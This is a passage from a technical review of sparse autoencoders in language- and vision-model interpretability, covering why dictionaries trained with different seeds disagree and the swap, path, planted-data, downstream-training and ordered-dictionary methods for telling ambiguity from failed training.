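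The largest cosine between a live atom in run A and one in run B is 0.67, so no atoms match at the usual threshold. The two runs reach the same loss with different dictionaries, but both failed, because one latent per breed would bring the loss to zero. Tang and colleagues prove that if an encoder can group sub-concepts under their parents, it can also split off a single child in this way. Nested concepts can therefore cause disagreement through failed training as well as through ambiguity.

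Ties of this kind become more likely as dictionaries grow. Suppose each run gets stuck in about 1,000 places, scattered at random, and each failure adds the same amount to the loss. The two runs' failure counts would typically differ by about 45, or 4.5%. If failures account for a tenth of the total loss, the two losses would then differ by less than half a percent. So equal losses between large SAEs are weak evidence that either run succeeded.

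Unequal losses don't rule out ambiguity either. A run may have a higher loss because one part of its dictionary has dead latents, while another part is only a harmless rotation of its counterpart in the other run. Approximate symmetries also leave small differences in loss, such as the half-percent difference in the L1 penalty for a slightly elongated cloud. Finding the ambiguous blocks requires testing each one individually.

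### Swapping a block between runs

Suppose run A has a disputed block of atoms and run B has a corresponding block of the same size. The swap test goes as follows:

1. Remove A's block, freeze the other atoms, refit the encoder, and record the loss L₀.
2. Put A's own block back, refit the encoder, and record L_A.
3. Insert B's block instead, with its encoder directions, refit the encoder for the same number of steps, and record L_B.
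4. Repeat the test in the other direction, inserting A's block into run B.

Refitting matters because the new atoms interfere differently with the rest of the dictionary. The replacement score is

(L₀ − L_B) / (L₀ − L_A).

A score of 1 means B's block lowers the loss as much as A's did, and a score of 0 means it does not help. A score clearly above 1 means run A had not reached its best loss. If the score is low in both directions, the blocks probably depend on other atoms that differ between the runs, so the next step is to enlarge the blocks and try again.

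A score of 1 does not prove ambiguity, because the swap also leaves the average loss unchanged if A's block and B's block represent different sets of rare features of equal value. Computing the score only on tokens where A's block fires can detect this. The score should stay near 1 if the blocks describe the same activations and fall towards 0 if they describe different features.

The blocks may also be equally poor. A block of a dozen atoms is small enough to search much more thoroughly than a whole dictionary, so we can test this by freezing the other atoms and retraining the block from a few hundred random starts. If many starts reach the same loss as the original blocks and none gets below it, both blocks are probably as good as they can be with the other atoms fixed.

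One run is enough to test a suspected rotation. The test randomly rotates that run's block within its span, then refits the encoder. The loss should stay the same if the subspace is round and rise if the features have definite directions.

None of the seed studies discussed so far ran this full test on disputed blocks, but Gerasimov and colleagues cite related work. One benchmark, under review at the time, evaluates matched latents from different seeds by substituting one for another. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that features can merge across dictionaries.

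Gerasimov and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to swapping the whole dictionary. They pooled atoms from several GPT-2 runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries of the original size. After tuning on about two million tokens, a dictionary made from the most recurrent atoms explained nearly as much variance as an original SAE. One made from the least recurrent atoms did worse than an SAE with random initial weights and the same tuning. Unstable atoms are therefore largely replaceable, but the experiment doesn't show what replaces them, because a dictionary of the least recurrent atoms also lacks the common concepts.

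### Following a path between two dictionaries

A swap compares two end points, but one can also change A's block gradually into B's, refit the encoder at each step with the dictionary frozen, and check whether the loss rises. The loss should stay flat along some path if a continuous family of dictionaries fits equally well, and should rise between the runs if they are at separate local optima.

The method comes from research on ordinary neural networks. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) defines two networks as linearly connected if the loss stays small on the straight line between their weights. Networks trained from the same initial weights with different data orders can be linearly connected, but networks with different initial weights usually need their neurons reordered first. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes matching neurons by their weights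 or by their activations, and credits Git Re-Basin with connecting two independently trained image classifiers. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) discusses the conjecture that reordering neurons can remove the loss barrier between independently trained networks.

For SAEs, matching the atoms already puts them in a common order. But a straight line may be the wrong path between two runs, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) distinguishes linear connectivity from connectivity along any low-loss path. Suppose two runs use perpendicular axes for the same four-dimensional subspace, and matched axes have a cosine of ½. Halfway along the straight line, some axes can have a cosine of ⅓ with each other, which changes the L1 penalty even if the subspace is perfectly round. A better path is exp(sK) as s goes from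 0 to 1, where R = exp(K) is the rotation between the two sets of axes, because the axes then stay perpendicular throughout. If the two sets differ by a reflection, reversing one axis turns it into a rotation.

For nested features, the right path between the two dictionaries is a straight line. As the child atom moves from a₂ + a₁ to a₂ − a₁, it passes through other members of the same family, so a TopK loss with spare slots stays flat. An L1 loss would instead fall towards a₂ + a₁. If the loss falls from one end of the path to the other without rising along the way, the run at the higher-loss end had not finished training under that objective.

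The red triangle from the previous section shows why one path is not always enough. Its activation is a₁ + a₂ + b, and the SAE has two active slots. Run A's compound atom is a₁ + b and run B's is a₂ + b. Halfway along the straight line between them, the compound atom is b + ½a₁ + ½a₂, and the best code with two latents leaves a squared error of 0.2. But if we move the atom from a₁ + b to a₁ + a₂ + b and then to a₂ + b, the error with two latents stays at zero.

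Some ambiguities have a barrier on every path. An example is an SAE with four latents, using one at a time, trained on eight points evenly spaced around a circle, each appearing alone. The best dictionary places an atom halfway between the two points in each neighbouring pair, with a mean squared error of 0.146. The neighbours can be paired in two ways, and both reach this loss. Halfway through rotating one dictionary into the other, the atoms lie on four of the points and the mean squared error is 0.25. No other path stays flat, because these are the only two best dictionaries. A rise in the loss between two solutions therefore shows that they are separate, but not that either one is poor.

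A flat path is also inconclusive if removing the block barely changes the loss. Dividing the highest rise in loss along the path by L₀ − L_A, the increase in loss from removing the block, accounts for this. The ratio is near 0 if the intermediate dictionaries work almost as well as the end points, and near 1 if the worst one is no better than removing the block. Two runs with the same initial weights but different data orders would be a useful comparison, since ordinary networks trained this way can be linearly connected.

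The seed studies discussed so far do not report the loss along a path between two trained SAEs. The nearest result is a theorem by Dalili and Mahdavi for one round feature under an L1 penalty. If a dictionary contains a full set of axes plus duplicates of some of them, turning a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss, so the dictionary is not a local optimum and a continuous path leads from it to one with lower loss. The theorem assumes the best possible code for every input, so it does not show that an SAE with a trained encoder would follow that path.

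### Planting the suspected structure

The swap and path tests examine dictionaries after training. Planted data (synthetic activations with a known structure) show whether a suspected cause would produce the observed disagreement. One starts from a trained SAE's atoms, as in the linear test described earlier, but keeps only those that recur. One then replaces the disputed block with a round subspace, a circle, nested features or another structure the earlier steps suggest. The control replaces the block with independent one-dimensional features that are equally common and strong. Finally, one trains SAEs on both data sets using the original recipe and several seeds.

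If the planted structure reproduces the disagreement and the control does not, that structure is a plausible cause. It should reproduce the whole pattern in the table, not just the share of unmatched latents, because many causes can give the same share. If the dictionaries disagree just as much on the control, the training recipe is at fault. If they agree in both cases, the suspected structure is wrong or incomplete.

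Published studies have done parts of this. The synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues is a linear control, but its features were equally common, so it gives little evidence about rare ones. In the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 80 ordinary features act as a control for the 20 crowded into a plane, and the same split appeared for other subspace dimensions and values of k. Bhalla and colleagues planted manifolds but did not report agreement on them across seeds. Building a matched pair of data sets from a real dictionary remains a proposal.

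### A worked case: GPT-2 at layer 7

The 96 TopK runs of Gerasimov and colleagues make a good test case, although the published figures cover only part of the procedure. They do not include the loss for each seed, so we cannot tell whether the runs reach equal loss. Short training is an unlikely cause because the share of unstable latents plateaus, and dead latents are unlikely too because the unstable latents fire. The figures also lack the linear control, which would show how many unstable latents the training recipe produces on its own.

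Simple tilings and rotated planes cannot explain the unstable latents, because their atoms would nearly always match at the 0.7 threshold. Higher-dimensional rotations could explain some of them, but these rotations should be ambiguous under both the L1 and TopK objectives. At similar explained variance, the L1 SAE had only about a ninth as many unstable latents as the TopK SAE. If both designs learn the same subspaces, rotation probably explains at most about a ninth of the TopK instability.

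The unstable share rises with k, which suggests that the objective does not fully determine the solution. Nesting and interaction both allow more possible solutions when there are many slots, as do redundant codes in general.

The effect of width is harder to interpret. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the share of unstable latents, but their number rose from about 1,300 to 3,300. We would expect both changes if wider dictionaries reliably learn features that smaller ones learn only in some runs, and use their remaining latents for still rarer features, but the changes do not rule out the other causes.

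The published figures therefore leave nesting, interaction, crowding, too few atoms and stuck training as candidates. To show how the remaining tests could decide between them, suppose that we examine one block in two of the runs. **All the measurements in the next two paragraphs are invented.**

The block has 12 unstable latents that fire on names beginning with particular fragments, such as "Tro", and one stable latent for capitalised names. The two runs' losses differ by less than the sampling error, and only 2% of latents are unstable in the linear control. The spans of the two blocks overlap by 0.93, compared with about 0.02 by chance, so the runs have not simply learned different features. The latent for capitalised names fires together with the other 12 in run A but does not fire when they do in run B, and this change in the sign of their correlation suggests nesting.

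Suppose swapping the 12 unstable atoms gives a replacement score of 0.97 over all tokens and 0.96 on tokens where run A's block fires, and none of 200 random restarts finds a better block. Along the straight path between the two runs' blocks, the loss rises only 2% as much as it does when the block is removed. With a small L1 penalty, the loss falls towards run B, and after retraining with that penalty, 11 of the 12 atoms recur. Planted nested features reproduce this pattern. We would conclude that nesting made this block ambiguous under TopK. If the replacement score were instead 0.97 over all tokens but 0.1 on those where run A's block fires, we would conclude that the dictionary was too small and the runs had kept different features.

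## Whether an ambiguous dictionary means an ambiguous model

Even if the tests in the previous section show that two dictionaries describe the same block of activations equally well, we need a further argument to conclude that the network itself has no definite features there. An SAE describes a network's activations, not what the network does with them. Researchers who study the disagreement between dictionaries also draw very different conclusions from it.

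### Five accounts of the disagreement

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for example, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose take their seed comparisons as evidence against this hope. But if runs differ because training gets stuck in local optima, as Paulo and Belrose also believe, the model could still have a single true list that no run has found.

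Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different widths instead of different seeds. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). To test completeness, they added latents from wider GPT-2 SAEs to narrower ones. A latent usually lowered the error if its atom had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the narrower SAE, so the narrower SAE was incomplete. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest atoms in an SAE with 768 latents had cosines of only about 0.3 with its atom.

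To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. It approximated each atom as a sum of about four parts. The atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, so they missed much of what distinguishes one atom from another. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives canonical units, and they are unsure whether such units exist.

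Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different dictionaries can describe the same geometry in equally valid ways. On this view the model is not ambiguous, because the curve or surface is definite and only the choice of atoms is open.

Song and colleagues think better designs and settings can avoid most of the disagreement. Their synthetic data also show how runs can disagree about features that are definite. In one test, 800 features fell into ten equal clusters, and the frequency of a cluster was proportional to one over its rank. The SAE had 80 latents and gave each cluster a number roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest gets one or two for its 80, so runs have little chance of agreeing on rare features.

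Peng and colleagues go further and propose that a unique set of atomic features exists. In their view, dictionaries vary because they have too few atoms or the wrong k.

| Account | Is there one true dictionary? | Why dictionaries differ | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Doubtful | Local optima | Agreement that rises with scale |
| Leask and colleagues | Unsure | Each width omits or combines features | A wide SAE whose atoms do not split |
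| Bhalla and colleagues | No, but one geometry | Equivalent bases or tilings | Disputed atoms that span different subspaces |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, if the uniqueness conditions hold | Design, settings and rare features | Disagreement at low loss with the right width and k |
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Too few atoms, or the wrong k | Common atoms that still differ in very wide SAEs |

These accounts can all be partly right, because one layer may contain features with a single direction, features that lie along curves, and rare features that the SAE has no room for.

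### A theory of atomic features

The theory of Peng and colleagues starts from the linear sparse model, with M features of which at most K are active. In place of the spark condition it requires half of the restricted isometry property: for some fixed γ above 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

The classical uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries of the same size. The new theorem allows a rival with m atoms and at most k active latents. If the rival reproduces every activation exactly and meets the same kind of isometry condition, it must equal the true dictionary, up to order, in any of these cases:

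- m = M and k = K;
- k < K;
- m < M and k < 2K.

No dictionary can use fewer active latents than the true one, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many on some inputs. This result requires the data to include every combination of K features, with values that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

The hardest part of the proof is to show that a rival with k < 2K needs at least M atoms. Peng and colleagues connect each true direction to the rival atoms that reconstruct it, then show that any group of true directions connects to at least as many rival atoms. By Hall's theorem, each true direction can therefore be paired with a different atom, so the rival has at least M atoms. Their theorem does not cover rivals with more than M atoms and k of at least K, so it does not rule out disagreement between dictionaries that are too wide.

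Real SAEs are probably too narrow, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, with the features ordered from common to rare. The tail mass

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + … + p_M

is the average number of active features that a dictionary of the m most common ones would leave out. Take any dictionary with m atoms and K active latents whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every feature for which

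pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

A feature is recovered if some atom has a cosine above η with the feature's direction and some latent predicts when the feature is active with an F1 score above η. The threshold η can be any value below 1, and the constant C depends on η but not on m or M. The theorem also assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that no feature always accompanies another, and that the values spread over their whole range.

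Two runs with different seeds can therefore both fall short of the best loss and still have to agree on the most common features. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a small vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

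The guarantee covers few features. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, it covers roughly the first m^(1−1/α) features for a dictionary of m atoms. Ignoring constants, α = 1.5 gives 16 features for 4,096 atoms and 51 for 131,072. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably loose. If α is below 1, the tail mass exceeds every pᵢ until the dictionary is nearly complete, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The latent frequencies that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope SAEs suggest α could be below 1.

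A third theorem covers nested features, in families of one parent and two children with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. If pᵢ is now the frequency of family i and T counts families, an SAE recovers the whole family when

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m/3),

with m/3 rounded down. Here recovery applies only to when the latents fire, not to their directions. Peng and colleagues allow the child's value to exceed the parent's, which rules out exact absorption but still permits a child atom a₂ − ta₁ for any t from 0 upwards. So even if the theory is right, two successful runs can learn different child atoms.

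### Tests on two embedding models

The theory makes three predictions. Many atoms in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts. And large enough SAEs should have latents for both parents and children.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that users can search and compare texts. The vectors have 3,072 coordinates in Google's Gemini model and 4,096 in Nemotron, which builds on Llama. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts, with k rising from 32 to 128.

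In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match at 0.7 in each of the five wider SAEs. When latents were matched by the correlation between their values instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of text data. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across each pair of mixtures. For PCA, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

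They used the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species as nested concepts. They found the single latent that best predicted each category and scored it on held-out examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" shows how a parent can disappear and return. The table gives the latent's direction in terms of atoms from the widest SAE and, for each two-letter beginning, the share of words on which it fires.

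| Latents in the SAE | Direction of the "a" latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a", plus a little of all four | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, but their atoms include part of the "a" direction. The atom for "ab" is 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules and explain them by the number of latents available. An SAE with one latent for pets, dogs and cats learns a blend of them. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can separate them all. The parent feature no longer disappeared when the narrower SAEs used k = 128, so the main cause may have been that k was too small.

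This is one reply to Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs had about 42 to 44 active latents at every width from 3,072 to 98,304. The wider SAEs may have learned compounds because they had too few active latents, not because atomic features don't exist. The two studies also treated different atoms as basic. Leask and colleagues wrote a wide SAE's atoms as sums of parts that resembled a narrow SAE's atoms, while Peng and colleagues wrote a narrow SAE's atoms as sums of a wide SAE's atoms. Being able to write one set in terms of the other does not show which set is atomic.

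### How far the results support the theory

The results show that much of a dictionary survives large changes in width. The number of persistent Gemini atoms rose from 303 in the SAE with 512 latents to 2,974 with 4,096 latents and 15,881 with 32,768 latents. This is what we would expect if wider SAEs recover more features.

About 30% of the atoms at a width of 4,096 did not persist, though. The seed alone may account for nearly half of these, since 13% of Gemini atoms had no match in a second run of the same width. The results at 32,768 latents are harder to explain by limited width. If two runs differ only because each keeps some of the rare features, a wider SAE should contain the atoms of both, and so match more of a run's atoms than a second run of the same width does. But 54.5% of atoms had a match in the second run, and only 48.5% had one in both wider SAEs. The comparison is not exact,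 because an atom had to match in two wider SAEs but in only one run of the same width, and the wider SAEs used a larger k. The unmatched atoms could also be molecules that split in the wider SAEs, but then many atoms in a dictionary of 32,768 are not features.

Raising k to 128 stopped the "a" latent from disappearing, but lowered the persistence of Gemini's 4,096 atoms from 72.6% to 58.7%. The theory offers a partial explanation. On average, only K − T(m) of the K active features are among the m most common, so a narrow SAE may need a smaller k than the theorem assumes.

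At a threshold of 0.7, some molecules also count as persistent. For example, the mixture of "ab" and "a" has a cosine of roughly 0.85 with the later "ab" atom. At 2,048 latents, the "a" latent keeps nearly the same direction but stops firing on most words with three of the four beginnings, a change that would not show up when matching atoms.

A partly ambiguous model could also meet the predictions. Rotated axes of a plane always match at 0.7, and the atoms of a coarse tiling have close neighbours in any finer one, so a model full of round planes and circles would seem to have persistent atoms that recur across datasets. PCA is also a weak baseline, because its directions must be perpendicular and depend on the variances in each dataset. The third prediction is not very specific, since a wider SAE offers more candidates for the best latent. For cities, no SAE reliably detected continents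 until Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as what continent a city is in.

They answer the objection about curves by showing that small sets of latents reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours. Correlations between the values of ordinary features can be enough to produce such curves, so a curve in the activations doesn't refute the theory.

The recovery principle, which holds for any η below 1, gives a stricter test. As dictionaries grow, the atoms that different seeds learn for a common feature should approach a cosine of 1 with each other, and their latents should fire on the same inputs. Axes in a round subspace would not converge in cosine, while tilings would converge but their latents would still fire on different inputs. Peng and colleagues compared seeds at three widths but reported only the share of atoms that matched at 0.7.

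The choice of embedding models also limits the results. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Users typically compare embeddings by inner products, and rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change those products. Nothing after the embedding therefore depends on a particular set of directions, so any atoms must come from the distribution of the embeddings alone. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

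### What later layers can add

In the earlier example, a layer encodes city locations as a round cloud in a plane, and no sparsity objective can pick out axes. But suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), where x₁ is how far north a city lies and x₂ is how far east. Their weights pick out the north and east axes even though the activations do not.

Another network could have the same activations and use them only in an attention head, which compares two tokens x and x′ by the score

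xᵀMx′.

If M is the identity matrix on this plane, rotating both locations leaves the score unchanged, so the computation has no preferred axes either. If M is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, north counts three times as much as east, so the computation has preferred axes again. An SAE on this layer would be equally ambiguous in all three networks.

Conversely, a dictionary can be reproducible even when the computation does not use its axes. If the cloud is slightly longer from north to south, for example, L1 runs might all produce the same axes, though the attention head with M equal to the identity treats every direction alike.

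Later weights could also settle the direction of a nested feature. A neuron with weight vector w receives

z₁(w·a₁) + z₂(w·a₂)

from "dog" and "border collie". If it responds to dogs and ignores the breed, then w·a₂ = 0. Among the possible child atoms a₂ − ta₁, this holds only for t = 0. But a neuron that responds more to border collies than to other dogs would pick a different t. If later neurons conflict in this way, even the computation doesn't determine a single child atom.

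### SAEs trained on downstream effects

Braun and colleagues brought later layers into the training of SAEs on GPT-2. They replaced the activations at layer 6 with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the network, and penalised the difference between the new and original output probabilities. A further version also penalised errors in the activations of later layers:

output difference + φ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …) + β(average squared error at later layers).

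All the SAEs used an L1 penalty and started training with 46,080 latents. The table compares three that raised GPT-2's next-token loss by similar amounts.

| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents | Live latents | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

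So an SAE trained on the output needed fewer than half as many active latents as an ordinary one. Much of an ordinary dictionary seems to describe structure in the activations that hardly affects the output. If the disputed latents belong to that part, their ambiguity reveals little about the computation. Removing unstable latents in the 96 GPT-2 runs had a small effect, which fits this idea, but nobody has checked whether training on the output drops those same latents.

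Of the three kinds, only the SAEs trained on the output alone disagreed across seeds. They also had much larger errors at later layers than the ordinary SAE did, so they reached the same output by a different route. Their disagreement shows that there are many ways to imitate the output, not that the original network has no definite features. The SAEs that also had to reproduce later activations agreed across seeds, but so did the ordinary L1 SAEs in this experiment, so the agreement does not show that later layers resolve the ambiguity of ordinary SAEs. A better test would be to train TopK SAEs with and without the downstream terms and compare the number of disputed atoms at equal reconstruction error.

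Even then, training on downstream effects cannot distinguish between two dictionaries that both reconstruct every activation perfectly, because inserting either reconstruction leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The downstream terms matter only when the SAE has to leave some information out. If later layers use only how far north a city is, the SAE can ignore east and place its atoms along the north axis. But if the two neurons above depend on both coordinates, any pair of axes that reconstructs the plane preserves their outputs. The objective would favor the neurons' axes only if it also rewarded latents that each affect few neurons.

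### Interventions and weights

A more direct test of what a network uses is to change an activation and observe the effect. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B between average positions, such as those for Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. They found similar changes when the model named colours from their numerical codes or described temperatures. The model therefore uses position along these shapes. This supports one definite geometry, but it does not favour any particular atoms, since every dictionary that spans the shape can produce the same movement.

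In the weekday experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the stepwise response of later layers shows that the computation distinguishes seven positions on the ring, although the ring alone might suggest that every position is equivalent.

For a disputed plane, one could add small steps in different directions and measure how much the output changes. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, and G the average of JᵀJ over inputs. A small step along a unit vector u then changes the output by an average squared amount proportional to

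uᵀGu.

If this varies with direction within the plane, the network depends more on some directions than others. If it doesn't vary, the test is inconclusive. In the location example, each of the two neurons is active for half the cities, so G is half the identity matrix and every direction has the same effect, even though the neurons' thresholds single out north and east. We could detect this only by taking larger steps or examining the weights.

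Another approach is to split each weight matrix into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any input. Each part would read from its own direction, and those directions could determine the axes of a disputed block. But the split may not be unique either, because a rank-2 matrix can be written as the sum of two rank-1 matrices in infinitely many ways. A weight-based method would therefore need its own comparison across seeds.

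### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Runs that differ only in seed share their objective, architecture and texts, so they can also share errors. For example, absorption under an L1 penalty may lead every run to learn the same distorted atoms.

Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on both the output and later activations. Many atoms were similar, but a separate group in the second SAE had no close counterpart in the first. Both objectives gave reproducible dictionaries of the same layer, so reproducibility does not show which dictionary captures the features that the network uses.

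When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different texts, 26% to 59% of atoms still matched. The matching atoms are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one dataset, but they could still reflect the biases of the TopK objective, which all the SAEs shared.

They also compared the two embedding models with each other. Of the 131,072 latents in each model's widest SAE, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the other SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared latents covered subjects such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Peng and colleagues suggest that sparse representations push different models towards the same concepts. But both SAEs were trained on nearly the same texts, so the matches may partly reflect the topics in those texts.

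A control with random weights, like the one Gerasimov and colleagues ran on GPT-2, would help separate the effect of the texts from that of the model. If SAEs on two embedding models with random weights also shared latents for tariffs and bearings, the match between Gemini and Nemotron would be weak evidence that the two models share features.

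## Choosing and reporting a dictionary when several fit equally well

When several dictionaries fit a block of activations equally well, a researcher can either add a rule that selects one or report only what they all share. A small L1 penalty is one such rule, since it breaks many of the ties that TopK leaves.

A selection rule can make runs agree without giving us any evidence about the activations. If city locations fill a disc, we could rotate every run's axes until the first one points towards Paris. The runs would then match only because we chose Paris, which is a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich. To test whether a rule does more than impose a convention, we can plant known directions in synthetic data and check whether the rule brings the runs closer to those directions or only to each other.

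### Ordered latents

In the ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues, each initial stretch of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If h is the TopK code, the loss is the average over ℓ of

‖x − (h₁b₁ + … + h_ℓb_ℓ)‖²,

where ℓ is a random cut-off point. Early atoms appear in nearly every term, so training gives them the most useful directions. Matryoshka SAEs work the same way with only a handful of cut-off points.

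For PCA, this loss removes the freedom to rotate the axes if the variances along them differ. In a round cloud, the variances are equal and the earlier symmetry argument applies to every term of the loss, so ordering cannot select axes.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best ordered SAE recovers the true atoms, from the most common feature to the rarest. The theorem assumes the spark condition and exactly sparse data. They already take the dictionary to be unique under these assumptions, so the theorem adds at most the order. A small example shows that it can fail. Two features have directions with a cosine of 0.9. One appears in 60% of inputs and the other in the remaining 40%, each with value 1, and the SAE may use one latent at a time. If the cut-off is equally likely to keep only the first atom or both, the true dictionary has an average loss of 0.2, because the first atom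 alone misses 40% of the inputs. An atom halfway between the two features reconstructs every input with an error of 0.05. The merged atom therefore has a lower ordered loss than the true dictionary, which is another case of hedging. The proof fails because it assumes that a dictionary with an unused atom can always be improved, which is false in this example.

Their main planted test had 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active at a time, and ten seeds for each design.

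| SAE | Agreement between runs | Agreement with true atoms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed cut-offs | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random cut-offs | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The ordered SAEs came much closer to the true atoms, so their advantage is more than a matter of convention. But it probably comes from better training, since these data have an exact sparse dictionary and the TopK runs ended with more than three times the error. Training also froze the atoms one after another, which suits an ordered dictionary.

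The table also shows why agreement between runs can be a misleading target. Two ordered runs agree at about 0.66, as expected if their errors were independent (0.814² ≈ 0.66). The TopK runs agree with each other better than with the truth, which suggests that they share errors.

In another planted test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, the ordered SAEs agreed about as well as TopK SAEs and had a higher error. On Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, the order of the latents correlated at almost 0.8 between runs, but the mean matched cosine over the whole dictionary was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs. Ordering helped only the early latents, with the cutoff somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

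### Parents first

Ordering does settle one kind of tie. In the nested family from earlier, the parent's atom is a₁ and the child's is a₂ − ta₁ for any t in a range. If the parent comes first and has to reconstruct the input alone, the error on inputs with the child is

z₂²‖a₂ − ta₁‖².

The rule selects the child atom that is perpendicular to the parent's, so every run should give the same t, apart from some hedging. This recovers the true directions if they are perpendicular, but if their cosine is 0.5, the rule selects t = 0.5 and the child's atom has a cosine of 0.87 with its true direction. The selected atom and the true direction fit the activations equally well, so perpendicularity is a convention unless we have some other reason to expect it.

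The *Tree SAE* of Cao and colleagues builds this rule into its architecture. It arranges latents in layers, assigns each child a parent, and sets the child to zero whenever its parent is zero, which rules out full absorption. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, so parents must again reconstruct the input without their children.

The tree could still vary between runs. During training, the algorithm moves dead children to parents that have accumulated a large loss, so two runs may place the same concept under different parents. A comparison across seeds should therefore check the parent–child pairs as well as the atoms.

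### Atoms built from data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the atoms to the activations. They reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres and build each atom as a weighted average of centres plus a small correction:

bᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + eᵢ.

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the length of eᵢ has an upper limit. Training changes the weights and the corrections but not the centres.

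On DINOv2, the mean matched cosine across four runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, while explained variance was almost the same (89.3% against 89.5%). Much of this large gain in agreement may come from a shared starting point. In the published code, atom i starts at centre i with no correction. If all the runs use the same centres, their dictionaries are identical before training, and training would have lowered the agreement from 1 to 0.927. Starting each run from a different random choice of centres would show whether training brings the atoms together.

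The averaging rule still allows an atom to point in any direction, provided the atom is short enough. Fel and colleagues standardise the activations to have mean zero, so zero lies inside the region that averages of the centres can reach. A larger latent can then make up for the atom's short length. Yet the trained atoms had an average cosine of 0.94 with their nearest activation, compared with 0.45 for TopK. We would expect this if the atoms had stayed near the centres where they started.

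Evidence from tests with planted objects is more favourable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 kinds, ran them through a vision model, and trained SAEs with one latent per kind. They measured how accurately the best single latent detected each object. On DINOv2, the method's accuracy was 0.945, compared with 0.814 for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score roughly 0.7, so the improvement is substantial. This shows that the method can recover definite concepts, but not that it can choose between dictionaries that fit equally well.

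The atoms also aligned better with the weights of the classifier that takes the activations as input. In ResNet50, with 32,000 atoms, the alignment score was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for TopK. This might mean the atoms are closer to what the network uses, but cluster centres might score well without any training, because a classifier's weights often point towards the average activation of each class.

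The method may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text activations.

### Pooling latents that recur

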